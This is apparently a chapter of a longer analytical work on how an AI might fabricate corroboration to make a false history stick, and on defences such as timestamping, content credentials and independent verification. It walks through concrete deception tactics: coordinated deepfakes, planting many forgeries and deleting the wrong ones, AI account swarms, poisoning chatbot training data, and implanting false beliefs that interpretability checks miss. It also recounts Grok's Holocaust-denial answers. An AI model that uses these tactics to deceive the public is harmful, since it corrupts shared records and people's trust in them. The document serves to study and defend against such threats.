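Someone who hears from a chatbot that a certain country started a distant border clash may later look it up. If nothing she finds agrees with the chatbot, she has good reason to drop the belief. To make a false account last, an AI would therefore have to supply corroboration, meaning evidence that supports the same story and seems to come from another source.

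### Synthetic histories

In *On the Horizon* (2022), Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, describes how a propagandist could change a society's account of an event with "compositional deepfakes", which are coordinated fakes placed among real events. He calls the result a synthetic history, a false account that seems to explain both the real events and the fake ones.

Suppose Country A moved troops to its border on Monday for an exercise, and Country B opened fire on them on Thursday. An AI wants people to believe that A attacked first. Following Horvitz's outline, it could proceed like this:

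1. It makes a radio message dated Tuesday, in which one of A's officers orders an attack, and a phone video dated Wednesday, in which A's gunners load their shells.
2. It tries several versions of the story on small groups and keeps the most convincing one.
3. It releases the fakes and arranges a real event to follow them, such as a protest by people who now think A's army is hiding something.
4. It watches how the public reacts and fills any gaps. If people ask why no other officer has mentioned the order, it adds a letter from one.

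Anyone who checks will find that A did move its troops on Monday, which makes Tuesday's message easier to believe. Horvitz also describes "interactive deepfakes", which imitate a person in a live call. The AI could use one to pose as the officer in an interview with a reporter.

Some of the fakes can be planted before the event. In "pre-positioning", a propagandist leaves material in an obscure place and draws attention to it when it becomes useful. Horvitz gives the example of the false claim that American-funded laboratories in Ukraine were developing biological weapons. The claim appeared on YouTube in November 2021, as part of a Russian television series, and drew little notice. When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, ten news sites that Russia controlled or strongly influenced cited the claim as a known finding from the previous year, and it then spread on social media.

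A reader in February could confirm that the claim was three months old and might conclude that nobody had invented it to justify the invasion. A cryptographic timestamp would not have helped her, because the video did exist in November.

Horvitz points out that a propagandist can plant several versions of a forgery and later delete the ones that don't fit events. The remaining version could then look remarkably well informed. Suppose an AI can't predict the answers to six yes-or-no questions about a coming crisis, such as whether shelling will destroy a certain bridge. It can plant 64 forged "secret plans" (2<sup>6</sup>), one for each combination of answers, and later delete the 63 that were wrong. The remaining plan will have all six answers right, which a single random guess would have only a 1 in 64 chance of achieving, and its old timestamp will be genuine. To expose the trick, someone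 would have to find the deleted versions. Horvitz therefore recommends monitoring states and organisations with a record of disinformation for material they post online and then remove.

Horvitz expected that software might eventually plan such campaigns. It would take a goal, a list of recent events, a budget and a deadline, then search for the mix of fakes and staged events that a simulated audience found most persuasive. This was a hypothesis in 2022. He cites no test of whether a synthetic history persuades people better than a single fake. The Ukraine campaign, as he describes it, relied on a television programme and cooperative news sites rather than deepfakes.

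### Why agreement persuades, and how a common source defeats it

People are right to take corroboration seriously. Suppose five sources report that A's officer gave the order. Each was certain to report this if it was true and had a 1 in 5 chance of reporting it if it was false, so each report has a likelihood ratio of 5. If the sources' errors are independent, the ratios multiply to 5<sup>5</sup>, or 3,125. A reader who started at 100 to 1 against the story would end at about 31 to 1 in favour.

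But one author may have produced all five reports. Let *q* be the chance that this would have happened if the story were false. For *n* sources, the combined ratio is then

1 ÷ (*q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.2<sup>*n*</sup>)

This ratio can never exceed 1/*q*, however many sources there are. If *q* is 0.05, the five reports together have a ratio of just under 20, and the same reader should still put the odds at about 5 to 1 against the story being true.

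| Number of sources | Ratio if all are independent | Ratio if *q* = 0.001 | Ratio if *q* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 25 | 24 | 11 |
| 3 | 125 | 111 | 17 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 758 | 20 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 1,000 | 20 |

When *q* is 0.05, a reader learns very little from a fourth source and almost nothing from a hundredth. She would learn more by checking whether the first three could have the same author.

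People often don't ask whether several reports rely on the same source. In a 2019 study by the psychologists Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil, participants read several articles that made the same economic forecast. They were about as confident in the forecast when all the articles relied on one original source as when they relied on different sources.

Propagandists fabricated corroboration long before AI. Meier (2025), in *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces*, a report for the Swiss defence procurement agency, describes a Soviet operation to spread the lie that the US army had created AIDS in a laboratory. The story first appeared in an Indian newspaper in 1983, and newspapers in Africa and South America picked it up. In 1986 two East German biologists published a hoax paper claiming to prove it, and in 1987 the American network CBS mentioned it in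 a broadcast. Meier calls this "information laundering", because each new outlet made the story look more credible and its origin harder to trace. People who came across the story in several outlets might have mistaken them for independent sources.

That operation took years and needed cooperative editors and scientists. Image generators have made part of the work much easier. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Nano Banana Pro accepts up to 14 reference images and can keep five people looking the same across pictures. An AI could therefore produce five "witness photographs" of A's gunners from different angles, with the same faces in each. Some generators can also search the web for details, so the street signs in the background might be accurate. Wu and colleagues conclude that agreement between pictures made from shared references is weak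 corroboration.

The limit of 1/*q* also applies to honest witnesses. If readers believe a single author could be behind any group of reports, five people who really saw B open fire will not convince them. An AI promoting a false history might claim that the laboratories and newspapers behind the true account all take orders from the same government, while concealing that it wrote every document supporting the false one.

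### Invented events and AI-made pictures of the past

Hobbyists have already made synthetic histories for fun. Meier describes an online community that uses image generators to illustrate events that never happened, such as a "Great Cascadia Earthquake & Tsunami" on the Pacific coast of North America in 2001. A real but much smaller earthquake struck Washington state that February, so someone who vaguely remembers it might accept the pictures. But an earthquake large enough to cause such a tsunami would have registered on seismographs worldwide. The hobbyists weren't trying to fool seismologists, so they didn't have to fake those records.

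AI-made pictures of the past are also common on social media. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) examined the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags, including #history and #trump, in Spain, Germany and Poland. About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI-made imagery, a far larger share than on Instagram. More than 80% of the AI-made imagery on TikTok looked like real photographs or film, and only about half of the posts containing it carried any disclosure that AI had been used. The #history results included photorealistic scenes of real events that no camera had recorded, and videos that put the viewer in the position of someone living in the past.

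These results cover a few days and a small set of topics, and they don't show what viewers believed. Many people probably take such videos as illustrations, like the paintings in a schoolbook. Labels may not help people who take them as real footage. Wu and colleagues report that Chinese authorities detained a man for publishing a fake video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing, even though he had labelled it as AI-generated.

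In 2025 the Auschwitz Memorial, which runs the museum at the former camp, warned that Facebook pages were posting AI-generated portraits of Holocaust victims. Some pages copied real victims' stories from the memorial's posts and added invented faces, while others made up the victims entirely. The memorial called this a dangerous distortion and asked people not to share the pictures. BBC journalists traced many such posts to a network of people, many in Pakistan, whom Facebook was paying for popular content.

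Those people seem to have wanted to make money rather than falsify history, and most of their posts expressed sympathy for the victims. Their posts could still help Holocaust deniers, who can point to a fake portrait and suggest that the genuine ones were made the same way. In the calculation above, the fake portraits raise *q* for the genuine ones.

### Accounts that simulate agreement

People also judge an account by how many others seem to accept it. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn that AI could fake this agreement too. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying their tone, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms.

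Such a swarm could join a gardening forum, a veterans' group and a local news page, behave like ordinary members for months, and then mention the same version of the border clash in each. A reader who belonged to all three would see people who seemed to have different interests and politics agree about the clash. Platforms often detect fake accounts by looking for groups that behave too much alike, and Schroeder and colleagues expect agents with different writing styles and posting times to be harder to catch. Those differences would also make it harder for a reader to estimate *q*.

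*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper on the threat in Africa, distinguishes several levels of autonomy. At one level, people still direct a set of AI-written personas, while at a higher level the agents revise their own intermediate goals and divide the work among themselves. Only the higher level matches the threat of an AI promoting a false history for its own purposes.

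A swarm of fake accounts might not have to be very large. In experiments published in 2018, Damon Centola and colleagues had groups of 20 to 30 people settle on a name for a face in a photograph, then added members who insisted on a different name. The groups tended to switch once the newcomers made up about a quarter of the group. Adding 100 fake accounts to a forum with 300 active members would reach that share. But the threshold may be much higher for beliefs about the past, because people arguing about a battle can appeal to evidence, which can't settle what to call a face.

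Human-run campaigns give reason to doubt that fabricated corroboration would change a society's account of an event. Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a large network of fake Twitter accounts around the 2016 US election. One per cent of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI could overcome the cost and speed limits on such operations, but they present the harms as conditional. Nobody has measured whether a swarm of AI-run accounts can change what people believe about an event.

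Schroeder and colleagues also describe two tactics that could weaken the true account:

- A swarm could harass historians, journalists and witnesses until they stopped speaking in public.
- It could accuse real people of being bots, so that readers dismissed honest testimony as part of a coordinated campaign.

Some propagandists might welcome exposure, because people who learn that a swarm has fooled them may stop trusting anyone. According to *Misinformation as Strategy* (Ecker, Spearing and colleagues, 2026), disinformation increasingly serves to create uncertainty as well as to persuade. But exposure would be a setback for an AI that needed people to believe a particular history.

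### When people reach the records through an AI

An AI might not need fake documents to change a society's account of an event if people rarely read the original documents. In *Shall androids dream of genocides?*, Makhortykh, Zucker and colleagues (2023) point out that older search engines ranked sources about an atrocity, while generative AI writes the account itself. They think archives might build such systems into their own search pages, and worry that users won't know which sources an answer came from.

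Many users don't look at the sources even when the AI lists them. Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google results page contained an AI summary, they clicked a link in the summary on about 1% of visits and an ordinary search result on 8%. When there was no summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits. For most of the searches with a summary, changing the summary would have had much the same effect as changing the records behind it.

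Chatbots have already given false accounts of well-documented history. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, told a user on the social network X that it was sceptical of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions without permission that week. Grok later posted that this change had caused the answer, but a chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence.

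In November 2025 Grok posted in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been designed for disinfection against typhus rather than for mass killing. Holocaust deniers have long made this claim, which resembles the one David Irving failed to defend in court. The Auschwitz Memorial publicised and condemned the post, and Grok's later replies described it as an error. French prosecutors added the post to an existing investigation of X.

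There is no public evidence that anyone planned these answers as propaganda. They are relevant because one fault in a widely used system can give many people a false account while every archive stays intact. They came to light quickly because historians and campaigners watch closely for Holocaust denial, but few people would check what a chatbot said about an obscure border clash.

Outsiders may be able to influence a chatbot's answers without access to the system. The "Pravda" network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, republishes the same articles across hundreds of domains. The sites are awkward to use and attract few human readers, so Schroeder and colleagues infer that the sites are meant for the software that collects text for AI systems. They call this strategy "LLM grooming", after the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots.

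Two audits from 2025 produced different results on how well the strategy works. NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network and reported that the chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues put 13 questions to four chatbots and found that only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, while 8% referred to a Pravda site. The questions probably explain part of the difference, because some of NewsGuard's prompts assumed the claim was true or asked the chatbot to write propaganda. Alyukov and colleagues also found that the chatbots cited the network mostly on topics with few reliable sources. If they are right, a propagandist would have trouble changing what chatbots say about the Second World War, but might succeed with an event that few reputable outlets had covered.

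Someone who controls an AI's training can go much further. *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) studies how to give AI models false beliefs for safety research, such as the belief that nobody is testing them. The established method is to train the model on thousands of generated news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the false fact as true. Sutradhar and Roger used 10,000 documents for each fact.

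The researchers then tried to train a single small model to believe any fact placed in a special field of its instructions. They counted the model as believing a fact if it acted on the fact without mentioning where it had come from. On simple questions about facts it had not seen in training, the model did this 9% of the time before training and 86% after training on ten thousand other facts. It sometimes invented authorities to support the false fact and dismissed the true one as outdated. It was more likely than a model trained on that one fact to back down when a user challenged it.

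Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs inside the model that it was registering the fact as false, and found very little. A user who asked such a model about the past might therefore get a false answer that a lie detector for AI couldn't catch. But training a model on a single false fact reduced its ability to tell real things from fictional ones, which might alert a developer who tested for it. The experiments covered only small models and isolated facts. An AI promoting a false history would also first need control over the training of systems that people use.

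Asking a second chatbot is a useful check only if the two don't share a source. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes how one AI system could report a piece of news and others could then absorb and repeat it. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026) mathematically models a similar loop, in which AI systems influence what people tell each other and then learn from the result. In this model, small errors grow over time if the feedback is strong enough, even if nobody is trying to deceive anyone. The result is theoretical and doesn't establish whether the feedback in real systems is that strong.

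### From individual beliefs to a society's account

A society's account of an event includes both what its members believe and what its teachers teach, courts accept and reference works print. Relatively few people decide the second part. A false account might spread widely among the public without reaching schoolbooks, or get into an encyclopedia before the public had heard of it.

An editor of Chinese Wikipedia known as Zhemao fabricated corroboration without AI. Over several years she wrote more than 200 linked articles about medieval Russia, full of invented battles, rulers and a great silver mine. The articles supported each other, and she used several other accounts to back up her work. She also claimed expertise she didn't have. Other editors trusted her until 2022, when a Chinese novelist researching the silver mine found that the Russian sources didn't support the story. By then,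 editors had translated some of the material into other languages.

Zhemao's hoax had most of the elements of the plan Horvitz described, including fakes that corroborated each other, ties to real events and simulated agreement. It worked on a subject that few Chinese readers knew about, and it collapsed when one person checked the references. An AI could write 200 such articles and the books they cited in an afternoon, although it would still have to get those books into libraries or persuade readers that they belonged there.

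The table sets out the steps by which a false account could become a society's account.

| Step | What people have observed | What is still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Someone makes fakes that support each other | Image generators can keep people and places consistent | Whether a long synthetic history would survive close inspection |
| The fakes reach a large audience | AI-made scenes of the past rank highly in TikTok searches | How many viewers mistake them for records |
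| Individuals believe the account | Chatbots have shifted undecided people's beliefs in experiments | Whether they could convince people who are sure of the truth |
| The account seems to have majority support | People have run large networks of fake accounts | Whether swarms of AI accounts would change more minds |
| Chatbots and reference works repeat it | Grok and Chinese Wikipedia have published false history | Whether an error could persist in several rival systems for years |
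| Schools, courts and newspapers adopt it | Governments have imposed false accounts, as with Katyn | Whether an AI could do this without a government's power |
| Most people reject genuine records | About half of Russians told pollsters the Moon landing was faked | Whether an AI could cause this deliberately |

Nobody has observed an AI, or a person using one, carry a single false account through all seven steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly distinguishes observed harms from risks of future capabilities when it discusses AI risks in general. It describes the evidence of harm from AI-generated media as robust, while the evidence for future risks comes from modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory.

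The steps may also reinforce each other. If a newspaper takes the account from a chatbot and the chatbot later cites the newspaper, one source will look like two. Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Epistemic Risks* that several such effects could combine. They identify three ways AI could damage a society's ability to form accurate beliefs: by persuading and manipulating people, by doing so much of their thinking that their own skills decline, and through feedback loops that narrow the range of ideas people and AI systems draw on. Some of the paper's thirty authors ran the persuasion experiments with chatbots.

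Each of the three could make the others worse. For example, someone who has stopped checking claims for herself is easier to mislead, and if many people repeat what misled them, the next AI systems may learn it from them. Yang and colleagues report evidence for each of the three, but consider it likely, not established, that they strengthen one another. They also say that everyone's ideas are already becoming more alike, which they call homogenisation, but they treat fragmentation only as a possibility. An AI promoting one false history would benefit more from homogenisation, because it could influence a few shared sources instead of many separate groups. Yang and colleagues add that AI could greatly improve how societies form beliefs, though they don't expect this to happen by default.

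### Rivals, competing systems and records abroad

A false account that spreads within one country may not be believed abroad. In the example of the clash, Country A has good reason to publish its own radio logs, and other countries may have satellite pictures of the guns. The Soviet version of Katyn never gained much official support outside the Soviet bloc. But rival states also lie, so their denials are weak evidence unless backed by something others can check. People may also ignore a rival's confirmation. Many Russians doubt the Moon landings, even though the Soviet Union, then the United States' rival, accepted them.

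Competition between AI companies offers similar protection. Whatever went wrong with Grok in May 2025 didn't change the instructions given to other companies' chatbots, so anyone who asked one of them could have found that it disagreed with Grok. This protection would weaken if one company dominated the market, and it would fail if the AI promoting the false account could interfere with its competitors.

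Schroeder and colleagues note signs that people are becoming more sceptical of unverified content and that demand for accountable journalism is returning. Independent news organisations could benefit from this. Some people are moving to smaller private groups, where a swarm may be harder to disguise. However, a false account of an event may last longer once it enters such a group, because outsiders can't see it to correct it. Platforms have a commercial reason to act if fake accounts drive users away, but Schroeder and colleagues expect them to aim for whatever level of fake activity keeps people engaged rather than to remove it all.

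Foreign archives are useful partly because the people who kept them often had no stake in the dispute. The last great Cascadia earthquake struck in January 1700, before anyone on that coast kept written records. It drowned coastal forests, and tree rings show that some of the trees died between the growing seasons of 1699 and 1700. Japanese officials recorded a tsunami that same month, but they had felt no earthquake and didn't know where it had come from. Nobody connected the two sets of evidence until the 1990s.

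## Preserving and timestamping records before they are disputed

The Japanese officials who recorded the tsunami of 1700 couldn't have known that anyone would use their notes to date an American earthquake, so they had no reason to falsify them for that purpose. Records that predate a dispute are valuable because nobody yet had a motive to forge them, and often nobody had the means. A timestamp can show that a digital file is old enough to have this advantage.

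### Today's forgers against tomorrow's detectors

In the example of the mayor accused of taking a bribe, *f* was 1 in 50,000 for a video from 1995 and 1 in 100 for one made now. If the video has no reliable date, a viewer has to use the higher figure, because someone might have made it last week. A timestamp from 1995 would let her use the lower one. Forgers could not have made the timestamped video with the better tools developed since then, but investigators can examine it with whatever tools exist when the dispute arises.

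A record timestamped today could therefore only have been forged with tools that exist today, but people will be able to check it with later detection tools. This is the main argument of *time stamping an urgent neglected ai safety measure*, a proposal posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in early 2023. The proposal calls for timestamping all public content, starting with the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library of web pages, books and films. It describes the work as urgent because nobody can timestamp a record retroactively.

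The storage would be cheap. The proposal puts the archive's holdings at about 780 billion items, and a hash takes up 32 bytes:

780 billion × 32 bytes ≈ 25 terabytes

A Merkle tree over those items contains almost as many hashes of hashes as there are items. A computer could recalculate these whenever someone asked for a proof, but storing them makes proofs much faster to produce and doubles the total storage to about 50 terabytes. At the disk prices in the proposal, that would cost between $375 and $725. The proof for any one item would need only about 40 hashes. Including spare copies, labour and running costs, the proposal's estimated budget is between $10,000 and $100,000 a year.

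### What the commenters doubted

One commenter thought the project would need at least one full-time engineer, at $130,000 to $250,000 a year. Another pointed out that computing the hashes would require reading the archive's entire content, more than 100 petabytes. The author admitted to having only looked at hardware costs and added a wide margin.

Timestamping an archive may not require reading every file. *How OpenTimestamps 'Carbon Dated' (almost) The Entire Internet With One Bitcoin Transaction* describes how Peter Todd and others timestamped about 750 million of the Internet Archive's files in 2017. The archive publishes a SHA-1 hash of each file, so Todd could collect the hashes with about sixty lines of code, without downloading the files.

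Edited files are harder to verify. If an image-hosting website recompressed its whole collection to save space, none of the new files would match their old timestamps. The author replied that someone could find the old version in an archive, prove its date and then argue that the difference doesn't matter. A commenter objected that this works only if an archive kept the old version, and the author agreed.

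The same commenter wanted somebody to hash a lot of web pages and see how many of the hashes they could reproduce a year later. Aturban, Klein and colleagues ran a similar test in *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web*, using pages that were already in archives and should never have changed. They downloaded 16,627 pages from 17 web archives 39 times each over 442 days. About 88% of the pages produced more than one hash, and roughly one in six of those produced a different hash every time. Many of the causes were innocent, such as banners with current information that some archives add to each page, and scripts on some pages that load different material on each visit.

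The files in which archives store these pages may not have changed, but the public usually can't download them. A sceptic who hashed the page on her screen would often get a mismatch, and an AI promoting a false history could tell her that this proved tampering.

Other commenters doubted that timestamps would make the Internet Archive's dates much more credible, since it would be very surprising if the archive had backdated anything. The author conceded that the gain might be small for now and became slightly less confident that the project was urgent. But an archive can change over several decades. Hackers might break in, a government might pressure it, or an employee might be connected to somebody under investigation. People might also distrust an honest archive for no good reason.

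In 2018, the American television host Joy-Ann Reid claimed that someone had fabricated old posts by tampering with her blog, the Internet Archive's copies of it, or both. The archive denied that anyone had hacked its pages. Aturban and colleagues note that the archive would have had a stronger case if an independent service had been checking the posts. Such a service could have shown that the archive's copies were unchanged, but not whether someone had altered the blog before the archive copied it.

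One commenter saw the obstacle as more social than technical. Hardly anyone timestamps their files, so in ten years nobody will find it odd if a genuine video doesn't have a timestamp. A missing timestamp is suspicious only in a collection where everything else has one. Todd relies on this to catch any corrupt archive employee who slips in a backdated file. But he found that his first attempt had left out an entire year of the archive and parts of two others because he had forgotten to copy some folders, and a forger could use gaps like these to explain why a file has no timestamp.

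### What people have timestamped

Nobody seems to have carried out the full proposal. In 2017, Todd timestamped whole files in the archive, but not the individual pages in the Wayback Machine, its collection of more than half a trillion web captures. Later, on the social network Mastodon, a user called verpcr pointed out that the page offering the 2017 timestamps had been down for more than five years. Todd replied that there had been no progress on working with the archive, and that he understood some of its staff refused to have anything to do with Bitcoin.

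*Timestamping through the Singularity* also reports that the archive was unwilling to cooperate. It describes timestamping the torrent files from the two unauthorised libraries and those managed by Anna's Archive, a similar project.

In *AI is Coming for the Past, too* (New York Times, 2024), Shapiro and Mattmann argued that historical records need protection more than new ones do. They were fairly optimistic about new content, because its makers can add watermarks, hidden marks that let people trace a file's origin. But once people learn to distrust anything without a watermark, everything older will be easier to question. They suggested that AI companies, which had already collected much of the world's digital content for training, should record timestamped versions of newspaper archives and other primary documents. The companies wouldn't have to publish the documents, because people could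 check a file by comparing its hash with the recorded one. This would avoid many of the copyright problems that had limited Google's book-scanning project. The companies would also benefit, since models get worse when developers train them on AI-generated text.

Shapiro and Mattmann's claim that later forgeries would then be "instantly detectable" is too strong. The archive would expose an altered copy of a newspaper page if it held the original, but it would do much less against a forged document presented as a new discovery. One of their own examples is the Zinoviev Letter, supposedly a secret message from Moscow to British communists, which the Daily Mail published four days before the general election of 1924. The letter's absence from a complete archive of everything in print the week before wouldn't have shown that it was forged, because a genuine secret letter would have been absent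 too. Relying on AI companies to keep the record is also risky, because an AI promoting a false history might be running on their computers.

### A photograph and the material around it

Starling Lab has timestamped material for several years. Its *Timestamp Verification* lists projects involving Reuters and a collection of drawings by Ukrainian children. The lab's most detailed historical project concerns Christopher Morris, an American war photographer who keeps nearly 700,000 images in filing cabinets. He is prepared to load them into a truck within an hour if a hurricane comes. According to the lab's *Preserving History in the Age of AI*, few such collections reach a public institution. At least one photojournalist a week offers an archive to the Library of Congress, which can acquire about one every five years.

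The project centres on a photograph Morris took of a screaming American soldier during the US invasion of Panama in December 1989. Someone could copy it and claim that it shows a different war. A hash of the image wouldn't help, because the image would be unchanged and only the caption would be false.

Starling Lab therefore also preserved the surrounding material. It digitised 131 slides, along with contact sheets, Morris's press credentials, his passport stamps and Time magazine articles, and recorded him describing the events. It then signed and timestamped a statement of how each item relates to the others, for instance that one image "is a contact sheet of" another. Anyone who claimed that the soldier was photographed in a different war would have to explain why the neighbouring frames and the passport stamps point to Panama.

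However, most of this material comes from one photographer and one laboratory, so a determined doubter could suppose they invented it all. The magazine articles are better evidence, because libraries may still have copies printed at the time.

The timestamps also came late. A sample record gives the picture's date as 22 December 1989, but the timestamp on that statement is from November 2024. The timestamp proves only that somebody was claiming by then that the picture was from 1989. Image generators already existed, so it can't rule out that one of them made the picture. The original slides are stronger evidence, since a specialist can examine the film. Manny Ahmed, head of the company OpenOrigins, says that if people can't prove a picture existed before generative AI, they can never again prove it is real. His claim leaves out film and printed copies, but it may become true of pictures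 that were digital from the start.

### Cameras that sign their pictures

For new pictures, the signing can begin in the camera. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. It works roughly like this:

1. The camera computes a hash of the picture, adds statements such as the time, the place and the camera model, and signs the result. This signed record is called a content credential.
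2. A photo editor crops the picture. If her software supports the standard, it records the crop and signs a new credential that includes the old one.
3. A reader's software checks that the picture matches the latest credential and that the signer is on a list of trusted signers.

A valid credential is evidence that the picture hasn't changed since the last signature and that a recognised device or program signed it. As C2PA acknowledges, it doesn't show whether the picture is true. A photographer can stage a scene, or photograph a screen showing a fake. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* checks that the subject was three-dimensional, to guard against the second trick. Edit histories can also have gaps. If someone crops the picture with software that doesn't support the standard, the next person to sign it vouches for the cropped version, and the history doesn't record the crop.

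Screenshots and most methods of uploading a picture remove its credentials, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A watermark can help software find a lost credential in an online database. But many genuine pictures will still have no credential, and C2PA answers "Maybe" in its own guide to the question of whether people should distrust pictures without one.

A fault in a camera can let someone get a valid signature on a fake picture. Nikon added the C2PA standard to its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025. Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack found that he could use the camera's multiple-exposure mode to get a valid signature on a picture from a camera without the signing function. He later made the Z6III sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. Nikon suspended the service and announced in September that it would revoke every certificate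 it had issued, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025).

Honest photographers also lost their proof, because Nikon told them that the credentials on their pictures were no longer valid. An independent timestamp wouldn't have saved those credentials, because the fault had been in the camera since the function was released. A timestamp helps when somebody steals a key years after a picture was signed. The pug picture still passed as genuine after the revocation, because verification software didn't check for revoked certificates by default. The service was still disabled in August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026).

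Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that Adobe's checking tool still accepted a picture signed with a revoked Nikon certificate, while another tool rejected it without mentioning the revocation. They could replace the timestamp on a signed picture without the checking software detecting the change, and could alter the location recorded by a Google phone. An unchanged picture file from a trial by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 but failed a year later. Golaszewski and colleagues consider the standard promising but advise against relying on it yet for journalism or legal evidence.

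Some camera manufacturers are trying to make the dates on images more reliable. Canon (2026) introduced a system for news organisations that adds timestamps from outside authorities. But the capture time still comes from the camera's own clock, and Canon doesn't guarantee that the clock is accurate.

### Keeping copies and proofs usable

A timestamp helps only if someone can still find the file. Shapiro and Mattmann write that Slovenia removed more than 18,000 people from its register of residents in 1992 and in many cases destroyed their papers. A copy in another country would have been outside the government's reach. If copies are stored in several countries, no single court order or corrupt official can remove them all.

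Copies can disagree, though, and Aturban, Nelson and Weigle (2017) set up a demonstration archive to show how. In August 2017, its saved copy of a NASA page showed the level of carbon dioxide in the air as 406.31 parts per million. In October, the same saved page showed 270.31. If a second archive had kept the first figure, a reader would have known that one of the archives was wrong, but not which.

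A hash published before the disagreement would show which copy had changed. *Archive Assisted Archival Fixity Verification Framework* (2019) proposes storing records of each page's hash in several web archives, and warns that a record in the same archive as the page doesn't count as independent. Hashes are also much easier to distribute than the pages. The 50 terabytes in the forum proposal would fit on a few large disks, while the archive's content would need about two thousand times as much space. But nobody can reconstruct a lost page from its hash, so the pages need copies as well.

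The proofs must also survive advances in cryptography. *timestamping through the Singularity* recommends hashing each file with several unrelated hash functions and publishing all the results, so that a forger would need one false file that matched every hash. Feeding the output of one function into the next would not give this protection, because a false file that matched the first hash would match all the later ones too. The essay also notes that its own timestamps rely on OpenTimestamps, which reduces everything it receives to a SHA-256 hash, so breaking that one function might be enough to defeat them.

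If SHA-256 did start to weaken, the essay notes, Bitcoin could switch to another function but existing timestamps couldn't. Their owners could renew them, however, a method that Bayer, Haber and Stornetta suggested in 1992. Take the letter from March 2024 that shows a minister ordering a police raid:

1. In 2035 cryptographers begin to worry about SHA-256, though nobody can yet forge a file to match an existing hash.
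2. An archivist combines the letter with its old proof, hashes them with a newer function and timestamps the result.
3. By 2050 SHA-256 is broken. A sceptic uses the new proof to confirm that the letter and the old proof both existed in 2035.
4. Nobody could have forged the old proof in 2035, so it is still good evidence that the letter existed in March 2024.

The archivist needs the letter itself to renew the proof. If she renewed only the letter's old hash, a forger in 2050 could produce a different letter to match it. She also has to renew the proof in time, so somebody must look after the collection for decades. Renewal wouldn't satisfy people who believed that an AI had secretly broken SHA-256 before 2035, because they could say the old proof was already a forgery when she renewed it.

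### Limits of timestamping

Forgers can timestamp their work too. Todd points out that if he had known in 2008 that Bitcoin's anonymous inventor was about to release it, he could have made fake documents naming himself as the inventor and given them genuine timestamps.

Timestamps could even improve the trick that Horvitz described, of planting many versions of a forgery and keeping the one that fits events. His propagandist has to delete the wrong versions from the web, where someone might notice, but a forger using timestamps never has to put them online. The forger could prepare a version for every combination of answers to 20 yes-or-no questions, about a million versions, and put them all in one Merkle tree. Nobody could tell from the published root how many there were. Years later the forger could produce the version with all 20 answers right and a genuine old timestamp. A document that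 somebody published at the time should therefore be treated as much stronger evidence than one that was only timestamped.

Including something nobody could have known in advance helps show that a recording wasn't prepared earlier. Starling Lab's *Time for Trusted Timestamping* (2024) gives the example of kidnappers who photograph a hostage with that day's newspaper. A camera could do the same by including the latest entry from a public ledger in the data it signs. If the picture also received a timestamp five minutes later, a forger would have had only those five minutes to work in. That would have been too little time for most forgers in the past, but it may be enough for an AI.

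Timestamping helps least with old material that nobody has digitised. If an archivist scans a 1916 letter today, the timestamp can't show that the paper is older than the scan. It can still protect the letter's wording against later changes, even if someone destroys or replaces the original. The archive can also sign and timestamp a statement of where the letter came from. If someone corrupts the archive in 2040, people will still be able to see the earlier statement.

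Preserving and timestamping records doesn't make anyone believe them, which was the point of the seventh condition in the forum thread. Starling Lab tried to make its Panama records easier to understand with a traffic-light display that shows whether a file has changed, who signed it and when. But a reader has to trust the display, and an AI could easily make a false one. The research project ARCHANGEL proposed protecting government archives with hashes because the public currently relies on the reputation of the institutions that run them. *Web Archives As Evidence* (2018) reports that ARCHANGEL's researchers thought people might one day accept such proofs the way courts accept DNA evidence, but only after a serious effort to explain to the public why they should trust the cryptography.

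## Independent verification that doubters can accept

Someone who doubts a timestamped record can ask for a check, but the check is useful only if she accepts the result. Whether she does depends partly on who carries out the check, as the experiment on election audits suggested.

### What independence means in practice

Independent verification is checking by parties who share no source, tool or interest that could make them all wrong together. A doubter can look for several things that checkers might share:

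- Samples: if builders reused a beam from an older house, every laboratory that dates the beam will get the wrong age for the house.
- Instruments and methods: laboratories that clean their samples in the same way may leave the same contamination behind.
- Funders: if one government pays all the checkers, they may all have a reason to please it.
- Software: two programs for checking timestamps may contain the same faulty code.
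- AI models: chatbots from two companies may have learned the same error from the same websites.

No group of checkers is independent in every respect. For example, most radiocarbon laboratories use the same calibration curve. Checkers need to be independent with respect to the particular doubt they are addressing. A second laboratory can show whether the first made a mistake, but not whether someone swapped the sample before either received it.

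### The Turin Shroud

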